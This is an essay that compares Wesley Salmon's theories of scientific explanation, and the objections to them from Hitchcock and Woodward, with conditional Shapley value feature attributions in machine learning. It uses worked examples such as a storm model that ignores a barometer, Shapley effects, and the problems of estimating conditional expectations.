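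Hitchcock found a pseudo-process that passes the new test. A shadow of constant size moves across a metal plate that has electric charge spread evenly over it. The shaded area always contains the same amount of charge, and the shadow doesn't interact with anything as it moves, so by Salmon's definition it transmits charge and is a causal process. The mark criterion correctly excludes the shadow, because charge added at one point would stay behind when the shadow moved on.

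One could reply that the shadow covers different electrons at each moment and so doesn't carry any charge along with it. But under the at-at theory, transmitting charge only requires having the right amount at each stage, which the shadow does. To exclude the shadow, Salmon would have to add that the charge at one stage must be the same charge as at the next, and then explain what makes it the same.

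Hitchcock also noticed that the definitions are circular. A conserved quantity stays constant in a closed system, and a closed system has no causal interactions with anything outside it, but the theory uses conserved quantities to define causal interactions. We can avoid this in practice by taking a list of conserved quantities from physics, as Salmon did. Hitchcock suggested keeping both theories as guides to recognising causal processes, without treating either as an account of what causation is.

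### Explanations as facts in the world

Coffa called Hempel's conception of explanation epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge, and Salmon's ontic, meaning that it concerns what exists. On the epistemic conception, an explanation is an argument that gives people grounds to expect an event. On the ontic conception, we explain an event by finding the place it already has among the world's patterns and mechanisms.

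Coffa took this further than Salmon did. He held that whatever produced an event *is* its explanation, and that the sentences we call explanations only report it. In 1976, a number of people fell ill at nearly the same time after attending an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Salmon wrote that nobody could explain the outbreak satisfactorily until investigators found the *Legionella* bacterium and its source. On Coffa's view, the explanation existed all along and the investigators discovered it.

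The two conceptions also differ over unobservable things. Instrumentalists think that scientific theories are tools for prediction and that science doesn't explain anything. But they could accept Hempel's model, because it allows explanations that use only laws about measurable quantities, such as the ideal gas law. Coffa thought this was a serious defect, and Salmon agreed. Their argument should persuade anyone who already thinks that science explains events by revealing hidden mechanisms, but an instrumentalist has no reason to accept that premise.

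Van Fraassen developed a different kind of epistemic theory, on which an explanation is an answer to a why-question and depends on the context as well as on the facts. He pointed out that someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam rather than Eve ate it, why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he ate the apple rather than a pear. Each question needs a different answer, although the causes of what Adam did are the same.

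Salmon eventually conceded much of this. In a paper published after his death in 2001, he wrote that statements of cause and effect almost always depend on context. But he also held that the complete network of processes and interactions "exists quite independently of our knowledge or interests". The network then determines which answers are true, and our interests only affect which parts of it we ask about. This keeps explanation more objective than van Fraassen would allow, but it also means we can't work out what explains what from a description of the network alone.

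### Beyond collisions

Woodward thought that Salmon's account works best for simple physical systems, such as a golf ball hitting a tree branch, where causes pass on energy and momentum by contact. Gases are much harder because nobody can follow every molecule, and it explains very little to say that a gas consists of colliding molecules whose collisions somehow produce its behaviour. Physicists instead make general assumptions about the speeds of the molecules and the forces between them, and derive an equation for the gas as a whole. Woodward asked in what sense this traces causal processes, since it doesn't describe the path of a single molecule.

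When a gas expands into a larger container at constant temperature, a complete record of the molecules' paths would not fully explain its new pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nearly every possible arrangement of the molecules with the same initial pressure, temperature and volume would have led to the same final pressure. This is an important part of the explanation, but it is not a fact about the paths the molecules actually took. The encyclopedia's other example is a freeze that raises the price of oranges. Every sale involves continuous physical processes, but whether customers pay by cash or by card makes almost no difference to the price.

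Salmon could reply that complete tracing is an ideal that good explanations only approximate. But then the best way to improve the physicists' explanation would be to add more detail about particular molecules, even if the result applied to fewer gases, and Woodward thought this wrong-headed. Salmon accepted in the 1990s that we can describe causes in more or less detail depending on the circumstances, but his definitions of processes and interactions don't specify which details we can leave out.

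Geometrical explanations cause a different problem. In general relativity, a freely falling body follows a path that depends on the shape of spacetime, which depends on the amount and distribution of mass and energy. The body is a causal process, but the theory doesn't explain its path by a force or a collision. Woodward compared special relativity's geometrical explanation of why moving objects contract with an earlier one by the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, who attributed the contraction to electromagnetic forces. Salmon's account favours Lorentz's kind of explanation, but the geometrical one replaced it. Woodward suspected that Salmon would deny that geometry explains anything, because Salmon had argued elsewhere that geometry is partly a matter of convention.

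The escape of an alpha particle from a nucleus is also difficult for Salmon's account. Physicists calculate its probability from Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, without following the particle along a continuous path through the barrier. This is awkward because radioactive decay was Salmon's best example of a homogeneous class, and he had used it to show that statistics can explain improbable events. If an explanation must also trace causal processes, it is not clear that anyone has explained the decay.

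Salmon hoped newer theories, such as quantum electrodynamics, would come closer to his requirements. Woodward doubted it, partly because physicists using that theory add up all the possible histories of a particle. Woodward also thought physics might show that some demands for a mechanism are mistaken, and Salmon allowed for this possibility in his 1984 book. Salmon later said his theory should hold in the natural sciences, including biology, but not in quantum mechanics, and that he wasn't confident it would suit psychology or the social sciences.

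Failures to act are a problem for causal process theories even in everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* lists omissions and preventions among the objections to Dowe's theory. One of Salmon's own examples is the crash of a DC-9 on take-off from Detroit. As he understood it, investigators concluded that the pilot had failed to extend the wing flaps. An action the pilot didn't take cannot transmit a mark or exchange momentum. We can describe how the air flowed over the wings with the flaps in, but to say that the failure mattered, we have to compare this with what would have happened if the pilot had extended them.

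### The blue spot on the cue ball

Hitchcock set most of these cases aside, because an account that covered only causal explanations would still be a great achievement. His main objection applies even to collisions. In his example, a pool player with blue chalk on her cue faces a shot in which the cue ball, the eight ball and the corner pocket are in a straight line. Her shot gives the cue ball momentum and leaves a blue spot on it. The cue ball hits the eight ball, which goes into the pocket.

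On Salmon's account, we explain why the eight ball is in the pocket by describing the cue's interaction with the cue ball, the cue ball's movement, the collision, and the eight ball's movement. This description is correct, but it leaves out that the cue ball's momentum made a difference and its blue spot did not. According to Hitchcock, explanatory relevance is a relation between properties, and Salmon's network only connects places and times. We can learn from the network that something about the cue ball mattered to the eight ball, but not which property did.

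The properties that make the cue ball a causal process are not all relevant to the outcome. The ball's momentum and its spot are both marks, because it would have had neither without the cue and it kept both as it rolled. The conserved-quantity theory excludes the spot, because colour is not a conserved quantity, but it still includes the ball's angular momentum and electric charge. Hitchcock says that only the ball's linear momentum is relevant to where the eight ball ends up.

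The same problem arises with the hexed salt and the birth control pills, which Salmon used as counterexamples to Hempel. If the witch touches the salt with her wand while casting the spell, she interacts with it. The pills dissolve in John Jones's stomach and enter his blood, so continuous processes lead from them to the state of his body a year later. The causal theory gives Salmon no way to call the spell or the pills irrelevant. Appealing to conserved quantities helps even less, because pregnancy is not a conserved quantity.

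This is a serious objection, because Salmon had rejected Hempel's model for admitting irrelevant factors. His 1971 model easily excluded them by comparing probabilities. His 1984 account kept those probabilities as the S-R basis, but Hitchcock found that Salmon gave them two roles. In some passages, the relevance relations are a first step in the explanation, and the causal network explains them. In others, they are only evidence for the causes that do the explaining. If they are only evidence, they can help us find out that the blue spot is irrelevant, but they can't make it irrelevant.

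Hitchcock suggested that causal relevance might consist of both probabilities and physical connections. In his reply, Salmon (1997) largely agreed. He observed that he, Dowe and Hitchcock all considered process theories of causation important and viable, but he now thought that an explanation needs both causal processes and relations of statistical relevance. He compared the causal network to a telephone network, whose map shows which lines are connected but not what anyone said on them.

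In this combined view, we use causal processes to exclude factors that have no physical connection to the event, and statistics to pick out the relevant properties of the remaining factors. The processes should also help in cases like the school rash, where the statistics couldn't show whether pupils caught the infection from a classmate at the next desk or on the bus, but we would know if we could trace it from one pupil to another. The statistics show that the blue spot is irrelevant if chalked balls go into the pocket no more often than unmarked balls with the same momentum.

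The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Salmon didn't develop this proposal in any detail, and doubts that it will work. An irrelevant property can be connected to the outcome both physically and statistically. Suppose Slims takes half of her shots carefully, and uses blue chalk for 90 per cent of the careful shots and 10 per cent of the careless ones, and white chalk for the rest. She sinks 80 per cent of the careful shots and 20 per cent of the careless ones. The ball then goes in on 74 per cent of the shots that leave a blue spot on the cue ball and 26 per cent of those that leave a white one, and the spot travels with the cue ball to the collision.

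Salmon's screening-off rule can deal with this case. If we divide the shots by the cue ball's speed and direction, the colour of the spot makes no further difference. But suppose the player becomes so skilled that every careful shot has the right speed and direction and every careless one misses, and she always uses blue chalk for careful shots and white for the others. The colour now predicts the result just as well as the momentum does, and the cue ball carries both, so Salmon's two requirements no longer distinguish between them.

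We could look at other players, who choose their chalk differently, and find that colour doesn't matter to their shots. But we would have to assume that it doesn't matter to hers, just as Salmon had to assume that what happened when the theatre managers cancelled shows at random also held for ordinary evenings. It would be simpler to swap her chalk without telling her and see whether the careful shots still go in.

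### Woodward's interventions

Woodward built an account of explanation around this kind of test. Hitchcock describes an early version, in which an explanation has to let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The law it uses must connect quantities that can vary, so that we can work out what outcomes other values would have produced. Newton's law of gravitation does this because it gives a different force for each distance. "All hexed salt dissolves" doesn't, because it covers only hexed salt, and using it as an explanation wrongly suggests that unhexed salt would stay solid.

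Woodward later developed this idea into an interventionist account of causal explanation. Roughly, X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X and is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Tossing a coin to decide whether to cancel a performance is an example, but cancelling whenever someone hears coughing backstage is not. Interventions don't have to be practical. Nobody can move the moon, but we can use Newton's theory to calculate how the tides would change if someone did.

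This account gives the right answers in the examples that troubled Salmon. Changing the colour of the chalk doesn't change the shot, and pushing a barometer needle down doesn't cause a storm. Keeping the pills from John Jones wouldn't affect whether he becomes pregnant, but keeping them from his wife might affect whether she does. The account also allows explanations that don't trace any processes. If we heat a sealed container of gas, the pressure rises, so the temperature helps explain the pressure even if we know nothing about molecules. We can ignore the molecules' individual paths because rearranging the molecules, without changing the temperature or volume, would almost never change the pressure.

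Salmon tried to say what causation is without assuming any causal facts, whereas Woodward's definition of an intervention already mentions causes. Woodward accepted this but argued that the definition isn't circular in a damaging way, because to test whether X causes Y we need to know about the other causes of Y but not whether X is a cause. His account also relies throughout on counterfactuals, which Salmon had tried to eliminate in 1994.

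Salmon's processes work better when a cause has a backup. In 1997 he granted that when we say a baseball broke a window, we presumably mean that the window wouldn't have broken if the ball hadn't hit it. But if a second ball was close behind and would have broken the window a moment later, stopping the first ball would not have saved the window, even though the first ball broke it. On Salmon's account, the first ball is the cause because only it touched the glass. An interventionist can reply that if we hold fixed the fact that the second ball never touched the glass, the window would not have broken without the first, which correctly identifies the first ball as the cause. But to know which fact to hold fixed, we have to know which ball reached the glass, and we find that out by tracing their paths.

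## How a conditional Shapley value is calculated

By 1997 Salmon held that statistical relevance explains an event only together with the causal processes behind it. A conditional Shapley value uses no information about causal processes. To calculate one we need a model, the input whose output we want to explain, and a set of other inputs to compare it with. The calculation uses conditional expectations to assign a value to each group of features, then divides credit among the features using a rule from game theory.

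### Dividing a joint product

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule for dividing credit in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrated it with a market in gloves. Some players start with a right glove and others with a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and an unpaired glove is worthless.

Suppose one player has a right glove and two players have left gloves. Game theorists call any group of players a coalition and write v(S) for what coalition S can earn. Here v(S) is one dollar if S includes the right glove and at least one left glove, and nothing otherwise. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is how much its earnings rise when the player joins, so it depends on who is already in the coalition.

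Under Shapley's solution, each player receives their average marginal contribution over all possible orders of arrival, with every order equally likely. Three players can arrive in six orders. The owner of the right glove completes a pair in every order except the two in which they arrive first, and so receives two thirds of a dollar. Each owner of a left glove completes a pair only by arriving second, straight after the right glove, which happens in one order out of six, and so receives a sixth of a dollar. In a competitive market, the price of left gloves would fall to zero because there are too many of them.

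We don't have to list every order. If there are M players, the number of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i is |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)!, where |S| is the number of players in S and 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1. Dividing by the total number of orders, M!, gives the weight of each coalition in the average:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is player i's Shapley value, and the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others.

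Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists four properties of the rule. The shares add up to what all the players earn together (efficiency). A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing (dummy). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share (symmetry). A player's share in a combination of two games is the sum of their shares in each (additivity). No other rule has all four properties.

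The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, which it credits to Shapley, because his efficiency axiom already covers the dummy property. Under that axiom, whenever a group of players accounts for everything that any coalition can earn, the group's shares add up to the total that all the players earn together. If one player adds nothing to any coalition, the other players form such a group, and so do all the players together. Both groups' shares add up to the same total, so the share of the player who adds nothing must be zero.

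Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several existing attribution methods under this rule and named the result SHAP. They considered methods that express an output as a baseline plus one number for each feature. If the numbers have to add up to the actual output, and a feature's number must not fall when we change the model so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition, then only Shapley values will do. (They also required missing features to get zero, which the methods they examined already ensured.)

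These results cover how to divide v, but not how to define it. A loan model doesn't specify an output for when only an applicant's income is known. Someone has to define that output, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that this definition is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

### What a group of features is worth

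Lundberg and Lee treated the features as players and defined the worth of a coalition as a conditional expectation. To find v(S), we take the values that the features in S have in the input we are explaining, and average the model's output over all the inputs that share those values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, X is an input drawn from the population, and x_S stands for the observed values of the features in S. If S is empty, v(S) is the average output over the population. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the output we want to explain. Lundberg and Lee chose an average because most models can't run with arbitrary inputs missing.

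The barometer example is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that a model returns 0.8 on days when the atmospheric pressure drops and 0.1 on other days. These are the true probabilities of a storm in the table of 1,000 days. The records also contain the barometer reading, but the model doesn't use it. On a day when the pressure drops and the barometer falls, the four values are:

- with no feature known, v is 0.24, the average output over all 1,000 days;
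- with only the pressure known, v is 0.80;
- with only the barometer known, v is 0.585, the average output over the 260 days when it falls;
- with both known, v is 0.80.

Two features can be added in two orders. If the pressure comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.24 to 0.80, and the barometer then adds nothing. If the barometer comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.24 to 0.585, and the pressure adds the remaining 0.215. The credit for the pressure is the average of 0.56 and 0.215, about 0.388. The credit for the barometer is the average of 0 and 0.345, about 0.172. The two credits sum to 0.56, the gap between the day's output and the average output.

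The same calculation for the other kinds of day gives:

| Pressure | Barometer | Model's output | Credit to pressure | Credit to barometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drops | falls | 0.80 | 0.388 | 0.172 |
| drops | does not fall | 0.80 | 0.621 | −0.061 |
| does not drop | falls | 0.10 | −0.312 | 0.172 |
| does not drop | does not fall | 0.10 | −0.079 | −0.061 |

The barometer never changes the output, but it affects how the credit is divided. When the pressure drops and the barometer fails to register it, the barometer gets a negative share, and the pressure gets more credit than on a day when the two agree.

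The dummy property doesn't require the barometer to get zero, because it applies only to players who add nothing to any coalition, and the barometer adds 0.345 to the empty one. Rozenfeld makes the general point that the axioms concern the value function and not the model, so a feature that the model ignores can get credit without contradicting them.

For a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, we can write the answer as a formula. Rozenfeld gives it for two features with weights β₁ and β₂, rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of ρ between them. The credit to the first feature is

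φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The formula holds if the average of each feature, given the other, is a linear function of the other's value, as it is for normally distributed features. The term β₁x₁ is what the first feature itself adds to the output, and the rest comes from the correlation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulated a model of this kind with weights of 1, 2 and 3, for an input in which all three features equal 1. When the features are independent, the credits are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.8, Rozenfeld's formula gives them credits of 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, both credits approach 2.5, even though the weights differ.

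### Salmon's partition and the Shapley formula

Salmon developed his model long before anyone applied Shapley's formula to machine learning, but the two calculations have most of their parts in common:

| Salmon's 1971 model | Conditional Shapley value | On a day when both fall |
|---|---|---|
| reference class | background data | the 1,000 days |
| prior weight | v with no feature known | 0.24 |
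| cell | inputs that share the observed values of the features in S | for the barometer, the 260 days when it falls |
| probability in the cell | v(S) | for the barometer, 0.585 |
| posterior weight | v with every feature known | 0.80 |

Shalizi restates Salmon's theory in a way that makes the match easier to see. In this version, the cells are sets of configurations of the predictive variables, and a difference between two configurations is relevant only if they belong to different cells.

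Salmon's model and feature attributions both explain a case relative to a reference class. In Salmon's model, the why-question determines the class. In a feature attribution, the analyst sets it by choosing the background inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts mortality. With older men as the background data, the attribution explains one older man's predicted risk relative to that of other older men.

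A marginal contribution measures statistical relevance in Salmon's sense. The barometer's marginal contribution to the empty coalition is the amount by which its fall changes the probability of a storm within the class of all days. Its marginal contribution once the pressure is known is the size of the change within the class of days when the pressure drops, which is zero. Salmon's definition of screening off, applied to the pressure and the barometer, therefore says that

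v(pressure and barometer) = v(pressure) ≠ v(barometer)

and all three values already appear in the Shapley calculation. Salmon used this relation to discard the barometer. Shapley's formula instead averages the barometer's zero contribution with its contribution of 0.345.

The largest difference between Salmon's model and Shapley attribution is that Salmon never asked how much of the change in probability belongs to each factor. He used many partitions to decide which factors to keep, but his finished explanation contained only one partition, whereas a Shapley value combines the comparisons from all of them.

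Salmon also attached little importance to the size of the change, which an attribution divides among the features. In his game with three pennies, he thought that learning which penny was tossed explains why the fair one landed heads, although the probability stays at 0.5. A model that returns the probability of heads for each penny would return 0.5 for the fair one, which is also its average output. If the choice of penny is its only feature, that feature gets a credit of zero. A credit of zero doesn't distinguish a feature that leaves the output at the average from one that has nothing to do with the output.

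The explanandum differs too. Salmon wanted to explain the storm, while the attributions explain why the model returned 0.80, and they would be the same on the 36 of those 180 days when no storm came. In Salmon's model the same facts can explain opposite outcomes, but a predictive model always returns the same number for inputs with the same features. The class of inputs that share all of Ana's features is therefore trivially homogeneous with respect to her score. As a result, the attributions answer a narrower question, and they would still add up exactly even if the storm model predicted the weather badly.

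### Dividing the degree of inhomogeneity

The attributions so far concern one day. Averaging a feature's credits over all the days doesn't show how much it matters, because the positive and negative credits cancel out. The barometer's credit is 0.172 on 260 days and −0.061 on the other 740, which averages to zero, and the pressure's credit also averages to zero.

One solution is to divide the variance of the output instead. It comes from global sensitivity analysis, a field that studies how uncertainty about a model's inputs produces uncertainty about its output. According to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), Owen proposed in 2014 to apply Shapley's formula with this value function:

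c(S) = Var( E[ Y | X_S ] )

To calculate c(S), we group the cases by the values of the features in S, average the output Y in each group, and take the variance of those averages over all the cases. Researchers call the resulting shares Shapley effects.

Salmon's degree of inhomogeneity is four times a variance of this kind. If Y is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of the cell averages is Salmon's σ². So for any set of features S, partitioning into the cells of S reduces the degree of inhomogeneity by 4c(S). Salmon used this quantity to compare whole partitions, and Shapley effects divide it among the features.

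In the storm example, c is 0.0784 for the pressure, 0.0417 for the barometer and 0.0784 for both. Multiplying the first two values by four gives the reductions of 0.31 and 0.17 that separated the two factors in Salmon's model. The figures for the model's output match those for actual storms because the model's probabilities are correct and, on days with the same pressure, the barometer has no connection with storms. Shapley's formula gives the pressure about 73 per cent of the variance and the barometer about 27 per cent.

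*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) points out that these shares are never negative and add up to one, which makes it easy to rank the inputs. They can't be negative because grouping the cases more finely never reduces the variance of the group averages. Sobol indices, an older measure, are harder to interpret when the inputs depend on each other. The pressure alone accounts for 100 per cent of the variance and the barometer alone for 53 per cent, so these figures can't both be shares of one whole. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes a Shapley effect as an average percentage of variance explained, which takes into account what an input adds to every group of the other inputs.

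All of the variance in the storm model's output comes from the pressure, and the 27 per cent measures how well the barometer can substitute for the pressure. We therefore can't tell from that average what the model uses.

### Estimating the averages

We could find every value of v in the storm example by counting days, because there were only two features with two values each. This is rarely possible with real data. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. Hardly anyone in the data will have exactly that height, so the estimate may be an average over a handful of people, or over only the person whose prediction we want to explain.

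The results can be badly misleading. In Ana's loan application, the average score is 10 per cent and her own is 35. If the bank records five features, including her customer number, and nobody else in the data shares any of her exact values, the estimate of v is 35 for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever feature arrives first is credited with the whole gap of 25 points. Each feature comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 5 points, even the customer number, which the model multiplies by zero. Any other model that gave Ana the same score and had the same average would produce the same attribution.

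One remedy is to average over people who are similar to Ana instead of identical, such as everyone within a few hundredths of a foot of 5.879. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, and with many features there are too few similar people. Reichenbach could use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but a Shapley value needs averages for classes of every width.

Other methods replace counting with a second model. We can assume that the features follow a normal distribution, for which formulas give the conditional averages directly, but the answers may be far off if the assumption is wrong. We can also train a generative model to produce plausible values for the missing features, or a surrogate model to predict the original model's output when some features are hidden. Chen, Covert and colleagues think the generative and surrogate methods are the most promising. They also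 warn that the error of any such estimate is hard to measure, because nobody knows the true conditional averages except in very simple cases, such as simulated data. An analyst who gets a surprising attribution may therefore be unable to tell whether it comes from the model, the correlations between the features or an error in the estimate.

The number of coalitions is a separate obstacle because it doubles with each new feature. With 20 features there are more than a million coalitions, and each needs its own conditional average. Calculating Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. The usual solution is to sample some of the orders at random. In simulations by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, estimates from samples settled immediately when the features were independent, and more slowly the more strongly they were correlated.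 *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) also describes calculating Shapley effects as potentially very demanding.

As a shortcut, Lundberg and Lee suggested assuming that the features are independent. We then keep the known features at their observed values and fill in the others from randomly chosen records, even if the combination makes no sense. Their widely used algorithm, Kernel SHAP, works this way. It gives conditional Shapley values if the features are independent, but otherwise it generally gives marginal ones, so attributions labelled SHAP often aren't conditional. Analysts who want conditional values can use other software, such as the R package shapr, which *midr* (2025) mentions.

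## Which of Salmon's problems conditional Shapley values repeat

Salmon's 1971 model excluded factors that made no difference, and it could exclude a barometer reading from the explanation of a storm. But it did not distinguish between different causes that produce the same statistics, its explanations depended on which factors someone had thought to list, and few ordinary explanations met its requirement of homogeneous classes. Conditional Shapley values have some of these weaknesses and also lack some of the model's strengths.

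### The barometer's two contributions

The storm model uses only the pressure. On a day when the pressure drops and the barometer falls, the barometer still gets a credit of 0.172, which is the average of two contributions:

credit = ½ × [v(barometer) − v(no feature)] + ½ × [v(pressure and barometer) − v(pressure)]

= ½ × (0.585 − 0.24) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.80)

The first contribution, 0.345, measures only statistical relevance, and the second, zero, is the result of Salmon's screening-off comparison. Papineau (1978) summarized Salmon's view as the claim that one event causes another if the two are associated and nothing screens off the association. The barometer fails that test, so the 1971 rule discards it, whereas averaging the two contributions only halves its credit. On this point the attribution does worse than the 1971 model, which Salmon later gave up.

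Salmon's rule would work even better on a predictive model than on the weather. With real storms, a symptom could stay relevant because someone had left out a cause or described it too crudely. But once we know every feature a model uses, exactly as the model receives it, nothing else in the records can change the output.

Rozenfeld interprets the two contributions causally. If we know which features influence which, we can add causes before their effects and skip the other orders. The barometer would then get nothing, since the pressure drives it, but it would get 0.345 if it controlled the pressure. Its conditional Shapley value is the average of these two values. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method treats a correlation as a causal effect that runs in both directions, and calls it "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective".

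The equality is exact, but the two orders could also be interpreted as orders in which somebody learns the facts. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines the value of a group of features as the prediction when all the other features are unknown. On this reading, someone who sees only the barometer fall should expect an output of 0.585 instead of 0.24, and this expectation is correct whether or not barometers affect the weather. The credit reflects the information a feature carries, and Sarpong and Commey call the conditional value the natural measure of predictive importance in the observed data.

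This reply works for someone who can see the barometer but not the pressure. It is weaker for the usual reader of an attribution, who has the whole input and learns nothing from the barometer because they already know that the pressure dropped. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also doubt that averaging the contributions makes sense. They treat each contribution as the answer to a separate question, and cite research showing that people choose the contrasts that matter to them and ignore the rest. The barometer's contribution is 0.345 for someone who knows nothing and 0 for someone who knows the pressure, and the average, 0.172, is not the right figure for anyone.

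The dispute remains open even among people who work on conditional values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives confidence intervals for these values but warns against presenting the conditional version as the only defensible one.

### The same credit for a cause and a symptom

The value function depends on the model and on how often the features occur together. It contains no information about which feature causes which, so two sets of features with the same joint distribution and the same model receive the same credits.

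The school with the rash has the same figures as the weather records. Suppose a model returns 0.80 for infected pupils and 0.10 for the rest, and doesn't use the seating plan. For an infected pupil who sat next to an infected classmate, the seat gets a credit of 0.172 and the infection 0.388, the same credits as the barometer and the pressure get. But sitting next to an infected classmate caused some of the infections, while a barometer doesn't cause a drop in pressure. The credits would also be the same if the pupils had caught the infection on the bus. Conditional Shapley values therefore repeat the underdetermination in Salmon's model in full.

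This problem is arguably more misleading in conditional Shapley attributions. Salmon's rule removed both the seat and the barometer, so his explanation left out a remote cause but also left out a symptom. The attribution includes both and gives them the same number.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, give a similar pair of cases. In both, a model's output is the value of one feature, which is correlated with a second feature that the model ignores. A court's model predicts that a convict will reoffend if the convict has reoffended before, and the second feature is race. A hospital's model predicts a heart attack if the patient has a high heart rate, and the second feature is obesity. Michiels and colleagues argue that the court needs an explanation that gives race no credit, to show that the model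 itself has no racial bias. They argue that the patient needs one that gives obesity some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and with it the predicted risk.

They solve this by splitting each conditional Shapley value into a direct part, which comes from setting the feature's value in the model, and a dependence part, which comes from what that value reveals about the other features. In the storm example, the pressure's 0.388 is all direct and the barometer's 0.172 is all due to dependence. This is an improvement because a reader can now see that the model never used the barometer.

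But the split gives race and obesity the same kind of credit, all of it due to dependence. Obesity is worth mentioning to the patient because weight affects heart rate, and the calculation doesn't include that fact. If a third condition caused both obesity and a fast heart rate, the credits would be the same, but losing weight might not help. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations are more intuitive than statistical ones, but they use conditional values because the causal relations between features are often unknown.

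Some defenders accept that conditional values can't identify causes but argue that they help researchers look for them. Chen and colleagues, who call conditional values "true to the data", tested them on the problem of finding which genes determine how a tumour responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a type of regression that tends to pick one feature from a group of correlated ones and ignore the others. When they ranked the genes by the average size of their credits, they found more of the 40 with conditional values than with marginal values.

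This is because the Lasso model sometimes picked a gene that was merely correlated with a true cause. Marginal values then give the cause no credit, whereas conditional values spread the credit over the whole group of correlated genes. Conditional values can't show which gene in the group is the cause, but a biologist who plans to test the top candidates in a laboratory doesn't need them to. Used this way, they serve as evidence for a causal explanation, which is the role Salmon gave to statistics in 1984.

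Even here, Chen and colleagues got about the same benefit from marginal values when they trained an Elastic Net, a regression that itself shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

### Which features to list

Salmon's rule could discard the barometer only if someone had listed the pressure. Conditional Shapley values also depend on which variables someone lists. Although a predictive model has a fixed list of inputs, a conditional value can assign credit to any column in the records, including columns the model never receives, so the analyst has to decide which columns to include.

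Kumar and colleagues call such a column a feature with no interventional effect, because changing it alone never changes the output. Chen and colleagues used health records for 25,535 Americans to show how much such a feature can affect conditional values. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then calculated conditional values twice, once for these four features and once with body mass index added. Body mass index got credit in the second calculation even though the model didn't use it, and the other features' credits became relatively smaller.

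The formula can even give credit to events that happen after the model has run. Suppose a model predicts each afternoon whether both leading actors will fall ill. It returns 0.64 if their food was spoilt and 0.01 if it wasn't, which are the probabilities from the theatre company example. The management cancels the performance exactly when both fall ill. If the analyst lists the food and the cancellation as features, then on a day with spoilt food and a cancelled show the food gets a credit of 0.322 and the cancellation gets 0.245. That is more than two fifths of the credit, although the model made its prediction hours before the cancellation. Salmon excluded later events in 1977, and an analyst could do the same, but this would be an extra rule and wouldn't exclude a barometer that falls before the model runs.

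Duplicate columns also affect the credits. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A and B, and then add a third feature, C, which always has the same value as B. With A and B alone, A gets

½ × (what A adds to no feature) + ½ × (what A adds to B)

With C on the list, A gets

⅓ × (what A adds to no feature) + ⅔ × (what A adds to B)

The weights change because A now comes first in only a third of the orders, and in the rest it comes after B or C, each of which reveals everything the other does. B and C each get

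⅓ × (what B adds to no feature) + ⅙ × (what B adds to A)

Together, these two credits are generally different from B's credit when there is no copy.

In the storm example, we can add further displays connected to the same barometer. On a day when the pressure drops and the barometer falls, the credits are:

| Barometer displays on the list | Credit to pressure | Credit to all displays together |
|---|---|---|
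| 1 | 0.388 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.230 |
| 5 | 0.273 | 0.287 |

With five displays, an instrument that the model doesn't use gets more credit than the only feature it does use. If the records contain the pressure twice, in two different units, the barometer's credit instead falls from 0.172 to 0.115.

Salmon's model doesn't have this defect. A second display divides the days into the same cells as the first, so it changes neither the partition nor its probabilities. The model also has no fixed total to share out.

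A defender can reply that duplicates should count as one feature. This works when the copies are exact, and an analyst can easily check for them. The right treatment is less clear for features that are nearly the same, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Kumar and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious whether two statistically related features should be separate players, though the choice affects the result. Even methods that estimate conditional values can differ in how much credit they give features the model doesn't use. The conditional version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, gives them none because the trees contain no information about them.

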